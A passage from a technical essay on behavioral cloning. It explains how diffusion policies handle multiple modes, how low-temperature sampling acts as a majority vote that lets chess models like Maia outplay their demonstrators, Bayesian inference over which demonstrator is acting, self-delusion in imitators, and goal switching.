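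Diffusion policies start from random noise and remove it over several steps until an action remains. Flow policies are similar, but they learn a velocity that carries the noise toward an action. Both usually train with squared error, but this doesn't have to bring the averaging back, because the network predicts from a partly noisy action. Suppose half the drivers steer at exactly −1 and half at +1, and the input is an equal blend of a recorded angle and standard Gaussian noise. If the blend comes to 0.5, the angle was +1 with probability 0.88, so the best prediction of the angle is 0.76. As the noise decreases, the prediction moves closer to +1, or to −1 if the blend was negative.

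*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proves that a policy that converts noise into actions too smoothly can't give much probability to many well-separated modes. If nearby noise values lead to the angles −1 and +1, the policy either jumps abruptly from one to the other or produces some angles in between. In two of the paper's navigation tasks with 16 valid routes, generative policies found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of runs.

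### Does multimodality explain their success?

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that diffusion and flow policies do well on robots because they can represent several modes. It compared flow policies with squared-error policies on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for both because earlier comparisons had often given the generative policies better networks. The two performed about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies had a clear advantage on only a few, which required high precision.

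The team then looked for separate modes directly by drawing many actions from the flow policy in situations that clearly offered a choice, such as when the robot could approach a T-shaped block from either side. The actions formed a single cluster. When the team replaced each action with the average of 64 samples, success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block task and from 80% to 76% on a precise tool-hanging task. If the samples had been split between two routes, averaging them should have lowered success much more.

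Pan and colleagues also retrained the policies on demonstrations from a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. The flow policy then succeeded 72% of the time and the squared-error policy 64%, compared with 78% and 58% on the human data. Variation in human choices may therefore account for part of the gap, but not all of it. A simple two-step policy came close to matching flow without learning a distribution. They conclude that flow does well because it refines the action in several supervised steps and trains with added noise.

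This doesn't show that averaging is harmless. Datres and colleagues estimated that the data in five standard simulated benchmarks contains only 1.0 to 1.2 distinct ways of acting per situation. They then recorded demonstrations of a surgical robot grasping tissue in two ways. A policy trained with squared error averaged the two and never succeeded, while another policy collapsed to one of them during training and still succeeded 85% of the time.

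The benchmarks contain so little disagreement partly because the same observation seldom occurs twice. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect using an artificial task with four valid ways to respond to every observation. They trained diffusion policies on 1,000 recorded actions. When each action came with a different observation, the policy memorized that one response and almost never produced the other three. When the data had 100 actions for each of ten observations, the policy used all four ways about equally. With 100,000 actions, one action per observation was enough for the policy to use all four. When data is sparse, a policy may in effect copy whoever was recorded in the most similar situation, even if it has the capacity to represent all the demonstrators.

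### When a mode disappears anyway

Sparse data isn't the only reason cloning can drop a mode it is supposed to cover. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started the T-shaped block facing exactly the wrong way, so that turning it clockwise or counterclockwise worked equally well. To balance the two directions perfectly, they put every demonstration in the same training batch as its mirror image. They then trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random seed. On average, each policy turned the block in the same direction in 97.6% of its runs, and that direction varied from seed to seed.

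The team traced this to how weakly the network responded to its starting noise. An exact calculation on the same demonstrations produced both directions about equally often, so the diffusion method can keep both. But at the noise level where the two directions begin to separate, the trained network responded only 5.6% as strongly as the exact calculation, and small imbalances from training pushed nearly every run to the same side. To correct this, they paired each recorded action with a nearby noise sample during training instead of a random one. In three simulated tasks with two modes, this made the less common mode 6 to 15 times as frequent.

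Losing a mode may not affect a policy's success rate, but it can matter when the policy serves as a behavior prior. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) used a flow policy trained on earlier data to propose several actions, and a second network to pick the one with the highest expected reward. The system kept improving through practice after they discarded the original data. When they replaced the flow policy with a single Gaussian, the system stopped improving.

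## Majority choice and policies that outplay their demonstrators

A policy can also lose minority behavior after training, when the computer picks its actions. The computer can sharpen the learned probabilities before sampling from them, which makes common actions more common and rare ones rarer. If most of the rare actions are mistakes, the policy may then play better than the people it learned from.

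### Temperature

The setting that controls this sharpening is the temperature, written τ. If the policy gives action a the probability q(a), sampling at temperature τ uses

q_τ(a) = q(a)^(1/τ) / Σ q(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as the policy learned them. As τ falls toward 0, nearly all the probability moves to the single most probable action. Always taking that action is called greedy decoding, or sampling at temperature 0.

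Suppose many of the recorded players faced the same chess position. They played the best move 40% of the time and each of four different blunders 15% of the time. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.0225 for each blunder. After renormalizing, the best move has a probability of 0.16/0.25, or 64%. As τ approaches 0, this probability approaches 100%.

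Now suppose the players share a mistake. The best move still has 40%, but one tempting blunder has 45%, and three other moves have 5% each.

| Temperature | Best move, four separate blunders | Best move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 24% |
| Limit at 0 | 100% | 0% |

With the shared blunder, lowering the temperature helps slightly at first because it removes the three rare moves. Lowering it further makes the policy worse, until at zero temperature it makes the popular mistake every time. Temperature never changes how the actions rank by probability, so it can't move a good but less common action above the popular mistake.

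A temperature near 0 amounts to a vote because the learned probability of an action is the weighted sum of the demonstrators' probabilities for it. Each demonstrator divides a vote among the actions in proportion to how often they would take them, and the action with the largest total wins. People who recorded more games have more weight, but playing slowly adds no weight, because every chess move is one step however long it takes.

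Researchers usually call this a majority vote, although 40% was enough to win in the example. The greedy policy can also choose a move that is no player's favorite, because it averages the players' probabilities instead of counting their favorite moves. Suppose two players each choose the same good move 45% of the time, but one plays blunder A the other 55% of the time and the other plays blunder B. The good move averages 45% and each blunder only 27.5%, so the greedy policy always plays the good move.

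### When the vote beats the best voter

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues say that a model transcends its experts if its average reward is higher than the best expert's. They prove that this can't happen at τ = 1 if the experts contribute equally in every situation. This is the single-decision version of the earlier result that a perfect clone gets its demonstrators' average reward, which can't be higher than the best demonstrator's.

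They then prove that the greedy policy beats the best expert if and only if sampling at every sufficiently low temperature does. (Their formula for temperature uses exp(q(a)/τ) in place of q(a)^(1/τ). The two give different probabilities at τ = 1 but the same greedy policy as τ approaches 0, and the proof needs only that limit.) Whether the policy beats the best expert at low temperatures therefore depends on whether the most common choice is good in enough of the situations that matter.

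A greedy policy can outplay its demonstrator even when there is only one, because random errors cancel out across one person's many moves just as they do across many people. Suppose a player picks at random among 30 legal moves 90% of the time and plays the one best move the other 10%. The best move then has a probability of 0.13 and every other move 0.03, so a clone that always chooses the most probable move plays perfectly, even though the player it copies is terrible.

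### Chess models trained on weak players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, an online chess site. Each model learned only from games by players whose ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, were no higher than a set limit. The models received only the text of the games, character by character, with no board, rules or ratings. The team rated each model by playing it 300 times against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

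At temperature τ = 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000-capped model. Under the usual rating formula, a 1500-rated player would score about 95% against a 1000-rated one. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

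The improvement came from relatively few moves. For each move the first model made in 100 games at τ = 0.001, the team sampled 100 alternatives at τ = 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature move raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. Weak players often play sensibly until one blunder decides the game, so a policy can gain a lot by avoiding blunders at a few critical moments.

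Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. As evidence, they measured the spread of players' choices in positions with more than 100 recorded moves and found that it was greatest in the data capped at 1000 and smallest in the data capped at 1500.

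This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The measure covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. It also treats disagreement between two equally good openings the same as disagreement between two blunders. The two successful models both stopped near 1500, so the ceiling might be partly due to using small networks that play from move text alone, whoever their demonstrators are.

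After about move 15, the model is usually given a position that appears in none of the recorded games, so there are no votes to count. It has to use positions it treats as similar to estimate how the players would have voted. Errors might cancel out in that estimate too, but the proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every expert has answered in every situation.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

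Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to outperform everyone it learned from. They tested each on simulated experts who write short paragraphs about fictional people and places, so they could control what each expert knew.

The first, denoising, is the vote described above. Each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief in place of each of the others. A small language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. About 20 experts give the right answer to any one question, and if the other 80 are scattered over 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets fewer than two votes on average. Abreu and colleagues made the experts' errors independent on purpose, so the experiment confirms how voting works but doesn't measure how often real people's errors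 are independent. They note that non-experts often share misconceptions.

The second, selection, can work even when they do. It requires people to contribute more on subjects they know well. Let g(a|x) be expert a's weight in the mixture on question x, and let r_x(a) be expert a's expected reward on it. For a model sampled at τ = 1 to beat both experts, the average of

( r_x(a) − r_x(b) ) × ( g(a|x) − g(b|x) )

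over the test questions must be positive. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who answers it more often. The proof writes down what it takes to beat each expert and adds the two inequalities.

Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer has the reverse accuracies. Each writes 80% of their answers on their own subject. On a test split evenly between the subjects, each would score 50%. On either subject, a model trained on their answers copies the specialist 80% of the time and the other person 20%, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. It beats both people without any change in temperature.

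This doesn't contradict the result that a perfect clone earns only what its demonstrators earn. On the questions they chose to answer, the lawyer and the cryptographer were also right 74% of the time. The model scores higher on the test because everyone has to answer questions on both subjects in equal numbers.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is right 90% of the time on everything, the other is right 50% of the time, and the better one writes 80% of the answers, the average is positive. The model still scores 82%, below the better expert's 90%.

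The third way, generalization, concerns questions that none of the experts could answer. One expert might know where a person works, and another might know which city that employer is in, while nobody knows both. A larger model trained on such separate facts, and on examples of combined facts that single experts did know, answered 34% of new combined questions, versus 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, since some expert can answer each of the two steps.

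### Do the Maia bots outplay their own players?

Maia is a family of chess networks designed to imitate people at particular skill levels. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s. Each network plays the move it assigns the highest probability, without looking ahead, so Maia in effect plays at temperature 0. The project's code page, CSSLab's *maia-chess*, notes that the networks play the same move every time.

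If the voting argument is right, such a network should play above its rating band, and Maia's makers say that every Maia does. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing against Maia 1100 to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes average out.

Public ratings support this for the weaker bands. In a 2024 listing, Lichess rated the bot that runs Maia 1100 at 1432 in blitz (fast games), 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical (slow games). *ChessArena*, a 2025 chess test for language models, puts it at about 1600. The Maia 1500 bot had a smaller lead over the players it was trained on, with Lichess ratings of 1662 in rapid and 1657 in bullet (faster than blitz).

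Maia 1900 doesn't fit the claim. Its Lichess blitz rating in 2026 was 1686, more than 200 points below the players it learned from, and a player's blog on Lichess reports a classical rating of 1728. So in blitz, the bots for the lowest and highest bands are only about 250 points apart, though their demonstrators are 800 points apart. The networks are also fairly similar. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions.

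These ratings are only a rough guide to strength. The Maia 1100 bot's three ratings differ by 150 points, even though the network would choose the same move at any speed, so part of the difference must come from the opponents. A bot with fixed replies is also easy to prepare against, which may lower its rating over time.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They built Allie, a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, and had several systems play blitz against people on Lichess. When Allie was set to its opponent's rating and sampled its moves at τ = 1, it performed at 1134 against 1100-rated players, close to the level it was imitating. Maia, using whichever network was nearest to the opponent's rating, performed at 1251. A greedy version of Allie reached 1799, but it was also set to imitate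 2500-rated players, so temperature can't explain the whole difference.

Maia performed at 2138 against opponents rated 2500. That result puts even its strongest network, Maia 1900, above its rating band, but the network's public ratings do not. Maia lost most of these games, and games against much stronger players measure strength poorly. The evidence that Maia 1100 outplays its demonstrators is good, but it is still unclear whether Maia 1900 does.

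Sampled Allie performed at 2136 against the same opponents and greedy Allie at 2260, so neither matched them. Adding a search that tries out possible continuations before each move, and searches more where a person would think longer, raised Allie's performance to 2528. Much of strong players' advantage apparently comes from calculation. Majority choice can remove slips from a policy's play without supplying calculation that the policy didn't learn.

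### What kind of player the vote produces

Majority choice does not remove every human mistake. According to Anderson and colleagues, when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In those cases Maia would have made the same blunder, since it plays the move it predicts. They also show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move that the networks predict people will stop playing only at a rating of around 1500. The networks for lower rating bands play this move, as happens with the 45% blunder in the worked example.

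The result is a player unlike any of the demonstrators. Suppose 1100-rated players each blunder on 10% of moves, each in their own way. A player would get through 40 moves without a blunder in only about 1.5% of games, while the greedy policy would do so in every game. The policy plays moves typical of 1100-rated players, but far more consistently than they do. It also lacks the strengths of the best players in the rating band. If only one player in ten notices a winning sacrifice and most of the others agree on a quiet move, the policy never plays the sacrifice.

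Majority voting also works only if each step is a real decision, as in chess. In the earlier furnace example, where two players waited different lengths of time before pressing a button, the cloned policy pressed it with probability 1/110 at each step, so waiting is always the most probable action. At τ = 0.5 the policy waits about ten minutes on average, and at τ = 0 it never presses the button, although both players always did. Lowering the temperature of a policy that acts 20 times a second can therefore remove the rare actions that accomplish something.

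A low temperature also doesn't make the policy act like one person from start to finish. Suppose three people walk through a park with three junctions, where the paths rejoin after each one. Each person turns right once, at a different junction, and otherwise goes left. A memoryless policy sampled at τ = 1 takes one of their three routes 44% of the time. At τ = 0 it takes the majority choice at each junction, which is left, so it always follows a route that nobody took.

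Whether that route is an improvement depends on why each person turned right. If all three were heading for the same exit and each took one wrong turn, the policy follows the correct route, which none of them did. If they were parents who each turned right to collect their own child from a different playground, the policy goes straight through the park without collecting any of the children.

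## Inferring from the history who is acting

In the park with three playgrounds, the memoryless policy takes routes that no parent took because it has no record of its earlier turns. If it receives that record and samples at τ = 1, it turns right at the first junction a third of the time, as the parents did. After a right turn, only one parent's recordings match the history, and that parent went left at the other two junctions. After two left turns, the only parent whose recordings match turned right at the third. Every walk therefore follows one parent's route to one child, even though the recordings contain no names.

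### The posterior over demonstrators

Let h_t be the history at step t, meaning the observations o_1, …, o_t and the actions a_1, …, a_{t−1}. Cloning still copies recorded frequencies, but now it copies how often people took each action after a given history. Write p(i) for person i's share of the recorded sessions and π_i for that person's way of acting. The best-fitting policy is then

π(a | h_t) = p(1 | h_t) π_1(a | h_t) + … + p(k | h_t) π_k(a | h_t)

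The weights p(i | h_t) form the posterior over demonstrators, the probability that each person is the one acting, given the history so far. Bayes' rule gives

p(i | h_t) ∝ p(i) × π_i(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_i(a_{t−1} | h_{t−1})

where ∝ means that the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Each person starts with their share of the sessions, and every action in the history multiplies that share by how likely the person was to take it. The world's responses cancel out, because a tree falls the same way whoever chops it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, use the same formula with a hidden feature of the task in place of the person.

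This policy still redraws a person at every step, but the earlier actions have updated the weights, and the result is exactly the whole-trajectory mixture. To see why, take any sequence of actions and let Z_t be the probability that a person drawn at random would take the first t of them:

Z_t = Σ p(i) π_i(a_1 | h_1) … π_i(a_t | h_t)

The policy's probability for the t-th action is Z_t / Z_{t−1}. The product of these ratios over a session of T steps is Z_T, because the intermediate terms cancel and Z_0 is 1. The policy therefore produces each sequence with the same probability as the whole-trajectory mixture.

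### An expert among novices

Suppose 10% of the players in a collection are experts, who find the good move 90% of the time, and the rest are novices, who find it half the time. A good move is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from an expert, so seeing one multiplies the odds that the player is an expert by 1.8. A bad move is a fifth as likely from an expert, so seeing one divides those odds by 5.

| Moves so far | Probability of an expert | Probability that the next move is good |
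|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 54% |
| One good | 17% | 57% |
| Three good | 39% | 66% |
| Five good | 68% | 77% |
| Ten good | 98% | 89% |
| Ten good, then one bad | 89% | 86% |

When the policy plays a game itself, the moves in the history are its own, so a lucky run of good early moves raises the expert's weight and makes further good moves more likely. About one game in ten ends up played like an expert's and the rest like a novice's. The average is 54% good moves with or without memory. But in a 40-move game, a policy without memory makes about 22 good moves nearly every time, while a policy with memory makes about 36 in one game out of ten and about 20 in the others.

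Memory also changes the result of majority choice. Suppose that in a tricky position, 60% of novices play the same blunder, while experts play the good move 90% of the time. A memoryless policy at temperature 0 blunders, because most demonstrators are novices. After five good moves, a policy with memory gives the good move a probability of at least 61%, so it plays that move. If the tricky position comes on the first move, both policies blunder, and for the policy with memory, that blunder is then evidence that it is acting as a novice.

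Only actions on which people differ provide evidence about who is acting. A recapture that every player would make does not change the odds, and neither does chopping a tree that wood collectors and house builders would both chop.

### Skill inside a chess model

A network could predict moves well without estimating anything about the players. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) looks for such an estimate directly. Two transformers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, learned to predict the next character in the move lists of 16 million Lichess games. The training data did not include the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, to decide whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050.

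For the larger model, the probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained network was right 69.3% of the time, so part of the signal doesn't depend on anything the model learned. Separating players of similar strength is also much harder. When the probe estimated a player's rating, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also altered the estimate and measured the effect on play. The "skill vector" is the difference between the model's average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and in 2,000 by weak players. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the larger model normally scored 69.6%, counting a draw as half a win. Subtracting the skill vector from its activations cut the score to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score only to 72.3%. The drop is weak evidence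 by itself because many kinds of interference would make a network play worse, although the model still made legal moves over 98% of the time.

A better test began each game with 20 random moves. The model's score fell to 16.7%, and the probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skilled. Adding the skill vector raised the score to 43.2%, which recovers about half of the loss. So the model apparently played badly in part because the random moves looked like those of weak players, as the formula predicts. The rest of the loss may come from how unusual the positions were.

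### Authors in text

Writing style carries the same kind of evidence. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on each of eight authors' books. Each copy predicted new text by its own author better than text by the others. The method confirmed that R. P. Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. These predictions supply the likelihoods that Bayes' rule multiplies to infer who wrote a text, but each model was trained on only one author, so no single model had to make that inference.

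*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) studied one chat model that wrote summaries while playing different characters and then, in its ordinary role as an assistant, judged whether it had written each text. The more uncertain the model was about a text's wording when reading as the assistant, compared with reading as the character who wrote it, the less likely it was to claim the text (a correlation of −0.88 across ten characters). The paper suggests implicit Bayesian inference as a plausible explanation, but the correlation could have other causes.

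A model that can recognize a writer may still not write like that person. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) gave the language model Qwen 3 32B five posts by each of 50 bloggers and had it write new ones. On an automatic measure of stylistic similarity, real posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and real posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. The model's posts scored lower than both, so they resembled the target blogger less than another blogger's posts did. The model may have failed to pick up what was distinctive about the samples, or later training as an assistant may have given it a style that five samples couldn't override.

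### Identity, plans and hidden state

A history can improve prediction without revealing who is acting. It may show what the person is in the middle of doing, or something about the world that the current observation leaves out. In chess, the current position contains nearly all the information needed to choose the best move, so if past positions greatly improve prediction, the improvement should come from information about the players.

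*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) measures that benefit for Maia-3, a successor to the Maia networks that takes both players' ratings as input. It compares 5-million-parameter versions trained with different numbers of past positions as input. Move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's top choice is the move the person played, was 54.0% with no past positions and 55.4% with either seven or 31. The gain shrank steadily as players' ratings rose.

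Monroe and colleagues offer both explanations, that people form plans and that their past moves tell us about them as players. The plateau seems to favor the explanation from plans. Seven positions cover only three or four moves by each player, and in the worked example three good moves raise the probability that the player is an expert only to 39%. Evidence about a person should keep building up over 31 positions, whereas a plan from 15 moves ago has often been finished or abandoned.

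This isn't conclusive, because the network already receives the ratings, which are probably the most useful thing to infer about a player. The network may also be too small to use a longer history. Some of the gain may come from learning which moves are legal, since the input doesn't state whether a player may still castle or capture a pawn en passant, which is allowed only immediately after the pawn's two-square advance. A cleaner test would supply moves from another game by the same person, which reveal the player but not the current plan. Those moves should help identify the player, since earlier researchers have identified individual players from just a few of their games.

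The formula for the posterior works as well for plans as for people. However, the person stays the same for the whole session, while a plan may last only a few minutes. A policy that tracks only the current plan can carry it out coherently and then follow it with a plan that a different person would have made.

VPT's policy has access to little history. Like the labeling model, it processes video in windows of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. It can also use stored results from earlier windows, so it may retain some older information. Collecting a log takes about 60 consecutive steps of holding down the attack button, so carrying out a single decision can fill nearly half a window. To continue a house begun ten minutes ago, the policy has to rely mostly on what is still on the screen.

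### When a policy's own actions mislead it

In the earlier park, where one person always goes left and another always goes right, a policy with memory picks a direction at random at the first junction and then keeps to it. Now suppose a single walker made all the recordings, and the park has two gates at the far end, only one of which is open each day. Before setting out, the walker reads which one is open on a notice that isn't in the recordings. The walker then goes left at every junction if the left gate is open, and right if the right gate is open.

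The recorded walks are the same as before, so cloning produces the same policy. With two people, the policy can safely treat its first turn as evidence of which person it is imitating, because nothing it observes later can contradict that inference and every walk it produces is one that a real person took. With the single walker, a left turn was evidence that the left gate was open only because the walker had read the notice. The policy turns without the information in the notice, so half of its walks end at a locked gate.

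*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model of the expert opens a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it opened, although the correct probability is one half.

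Feedback from the world may not be enough to correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm, pulls it 60% of the time and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. Seeing the expert pull an arm therefore multiplies by 6 the odds that it, rather than any other given arm, is the best one. A pull that doesn't pay divides those odds by 3. If the policy treats its own pulls as the expert's, each unpaid pull therefore doubles the odds that the arm it pulled is the best one. In one sample run, the policy pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and was paid five times.

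The error comes from one factor in Bayes' rule. Let c be the hidden fact, here the best arm, and let π_E be the expert's policy. A cloned policy in effect uses

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) × Π π_E(a_s | c) × Π P(o_s | c, a_s)

where Π multiplies over the steps so far. When the policy has chosen the actions itself, the correct rule is

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) × Π P(o_s | c, a_s)

The second rule treats the policy's actions as interventions, so only their results count as evidence. In the three runs Ortega and colleagues show with this rule, the policy tried several arms and then settled on the best one.

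Swamy and colleagues ran a similar five-armed task for 2,000 steps, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. The policy that counted its own actions as the expert's matched the expert at some settings. At others it kept pulling its first arm and did no better than chance, and a small change in the settings could switch it between these outcomes. The outcome depends on whether pulling a wrong arm adds more false evidence than the feedback removes. So an expert who makes more mistakes can be safer to imitate, because each of the expert's actions is then weaker evidence about the hidden fact.

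The team also trained policies to control simulated running robots whose target speed only the teacher could observe from the start. The cloned policy performed worse when given the last five time steps than when given only the current one. Developers of self-driving cars had already seen the same problem in policies that kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

VPT's early idling, which took up more than 95% of its steps, could be a case of this, although Baker and colleagues don't describe it that way. A player may stand still while waiting for something out of view to finish. A policy that stopped for no reason would then have a history like that player's, so it would keep waiting. Imperfect fitting could also cause the idling, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

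Language models face both kinds of unknown. If a model begins a story in one of many possible styles, it can safely treat its opening sentence as evidence of which author it is imitating. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this inference is harmful. A model without information about who wrote a research paper outputs a guess, "Maxwell". People who write such a sentence usually know the answer, so once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

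### Limits on the harmless case

Inferring who is acting keeps the policy faithful to its demonstrators, but it can still do harm. If an imperfectly trained policy makes a slip that an expert wouldn't have made, the slip becomes evidence that a novice is acting, and the policy's later moves get worse. Karvonen's games with random openings show how much a bad history can weaken play.

A different problem arises when someone asks the policy to succeed as well as to imitate. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. The demonstrators choose at random. Two thirds of their winning games start with a heart, because few players who start with a diamond choose two more. A policy told to act like a winner therefore starts with a heart two thirds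 of the time, even though it would have followed a diamond with two more. Its first choice reflects what an average demonstrator would do next, which is a poor guide to what the policy would do.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to let the policy observe what the demonstrator knew. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations are often rich enough to reveal the hidden fact anyway, and no delusion arises if nothing relevant is hidden.

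Otherwise the policy needs to learn from its own actions. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the policy acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done. The penalty depends on the expert's action, but the policy's action stays in the history. The policy chose that action without knowing the hidden fact, so training teaches it not to infer anything about the fact from the action. DAgger, an older method, also has an expert label the situations the policy reaches with the actions the expert would take.

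Swamy and colleagues prove that methods of this kind can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the policy can recover from early mistakes. The same holds for methods such as GAIL. Cloning has no such guarantee, because its early mistakes can mislead it for the rest of the session.

Douglas and colleagues started with a policy that had learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from experts. The experts knew the whole code, including the last five settings, which changed every time. The policy was then retrained without an expert on games it had played itself, including its failures. The paper's measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected the policy's predictions about the lock but couldn't supply the missing part of the code.

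A fixed collection of web videos allows none of this. Suppose the recorded expert opened the first box and the policy opens the second. The recording doesn't show what would have happened if the second box had been opened that day, and any recording in which the expert opened the second box comes from a day when the prize was there. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from such data alone an open problem, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve it. Some cases are still tractable. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers drivers who hear car horns that are missing from the video, and gives an algorithm that determines whether imitation is possible. The algorithm requires a diagram of which variables affect which others, and nobody has such a diagram for 70,000 hours of Minecraft video.

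Treating actions as interventions also has a drawback when the demonstrators are different people. In the two-person park, the turns are the only evidence of who is walking. A policy that ignored its own turns would keep the probability of each person at one half and draw a new person at every junction, which reproduces the per-step mixture. Live teaching can have the same effect if the two people alternate as teacher and each always calls for their own direction. It works better if both teachers accept the route already under way. The person who usually goes right would then tell a policy on the left-hand route to keep left.

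## Conflicting goals and goal switching

A policy whose memory covers the whole session can continue the project it started. Most policies have a much shorter memory, and even a simple Minecraft house takes about ten minutes to build. If the demonstrators had different goals, a policy with a short memory can start one demonstrator's project and switch to another's partway through.

### What goal coherence means

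A session is goal-coherent if a single goal, of a kind that some demonstrator had, explains it from start to finish. Let P(x | g) be the probability that someone pursuing goal g would produce session x. In a coherent session, P(x | g) is about as high for at least one g as it is for the sessions of people who had that goal. In an incoherent session, each stretch of a few minutes fits some goal, but no single goal fits the whole session.

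Suppose a builder is ten times as likely as a wood collector to spend a given minute building a house, and a collector is ten times as likely as a builder to spend it only collecting wood. In a session with five minutes of building and then five of collecting, each goal fits only five of the ten minutes well. Under either goal, the session is therefore about 100,000 times less likely than one that fits that goal throughout.

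Goal switching means changing purpose midway in a way that no single demonstrator would. A builder who chops wood, digs sand and then lays a wall is not switching goals, because each task is part of building a house. People also get bored and abandon things, so a change of purpose is not always goal switching.

Coherence is separate from skill. A novice who spends an hour building a crooked house is acting coherently. A policy that chops wood quickly and lays half a wall neatly is incoherent if it then leaves to look for diamonds. A policy can also vary its methods without becoming less coherent, for example by dragging planks into a grid to make one crafting table and using the recipe book for the next. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) lists operators' styles, their imperfect execution and their unobserved long-term intentions as separate difficulties in human data.

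Success rates can miss these differences. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on a robot arm that has to reach a finish line past six obstacles. The 96 human demonstrations used 24 different routes equally often. Plain cloning reached the line every time, but its distribution of routes was 1.917 away from the demonstrators', on a scale where 2 means no overlap. A policy that always takes the same one of the 24 routes would get the same value. Here the policy lost only variety, but a success rate also would not show whether a policy changed routes halfway.

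### Where paths cross

A policy can switch goals when two demonstrators with different goals reach the same situation, nothing in that situation shows which goal is being pursued, and the policy's memory no longer includes the last action that did. The policy's estimate of the goal then depends only on how common each goal is among demonstrators who reach that situation.

Suppose builders and collectors are equally common in a forest. A policy that is building a house goes there four times for wood, and each trip is long enough for it to forget the house. It is then equally likely to leave the forest as a builder or a collector, so it leaves as a builder all four times in only one session out of 16. The half-built wall would show that it had been building, but only if the policy walks back to where it can see the wall.

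In *GTI*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced such switches on a real robot. In half of their kitchen demonstrations, people steered the arm to take bread from the table, put it in a bowl and place the bowl in an oven. In the other half, they took the bread out of a covered container, put it in the same bowl and served it on a plate. The paths cross when the bread is in the bowl. The researchers trained a policy to propose varied next steps, without specifying which outcome to reach. Of its successful runs that began with bread on the table, 50% ended at the plate, a route no demonstrator had shown. Of those that began with bread in the covered container, 42% ended at the oven.

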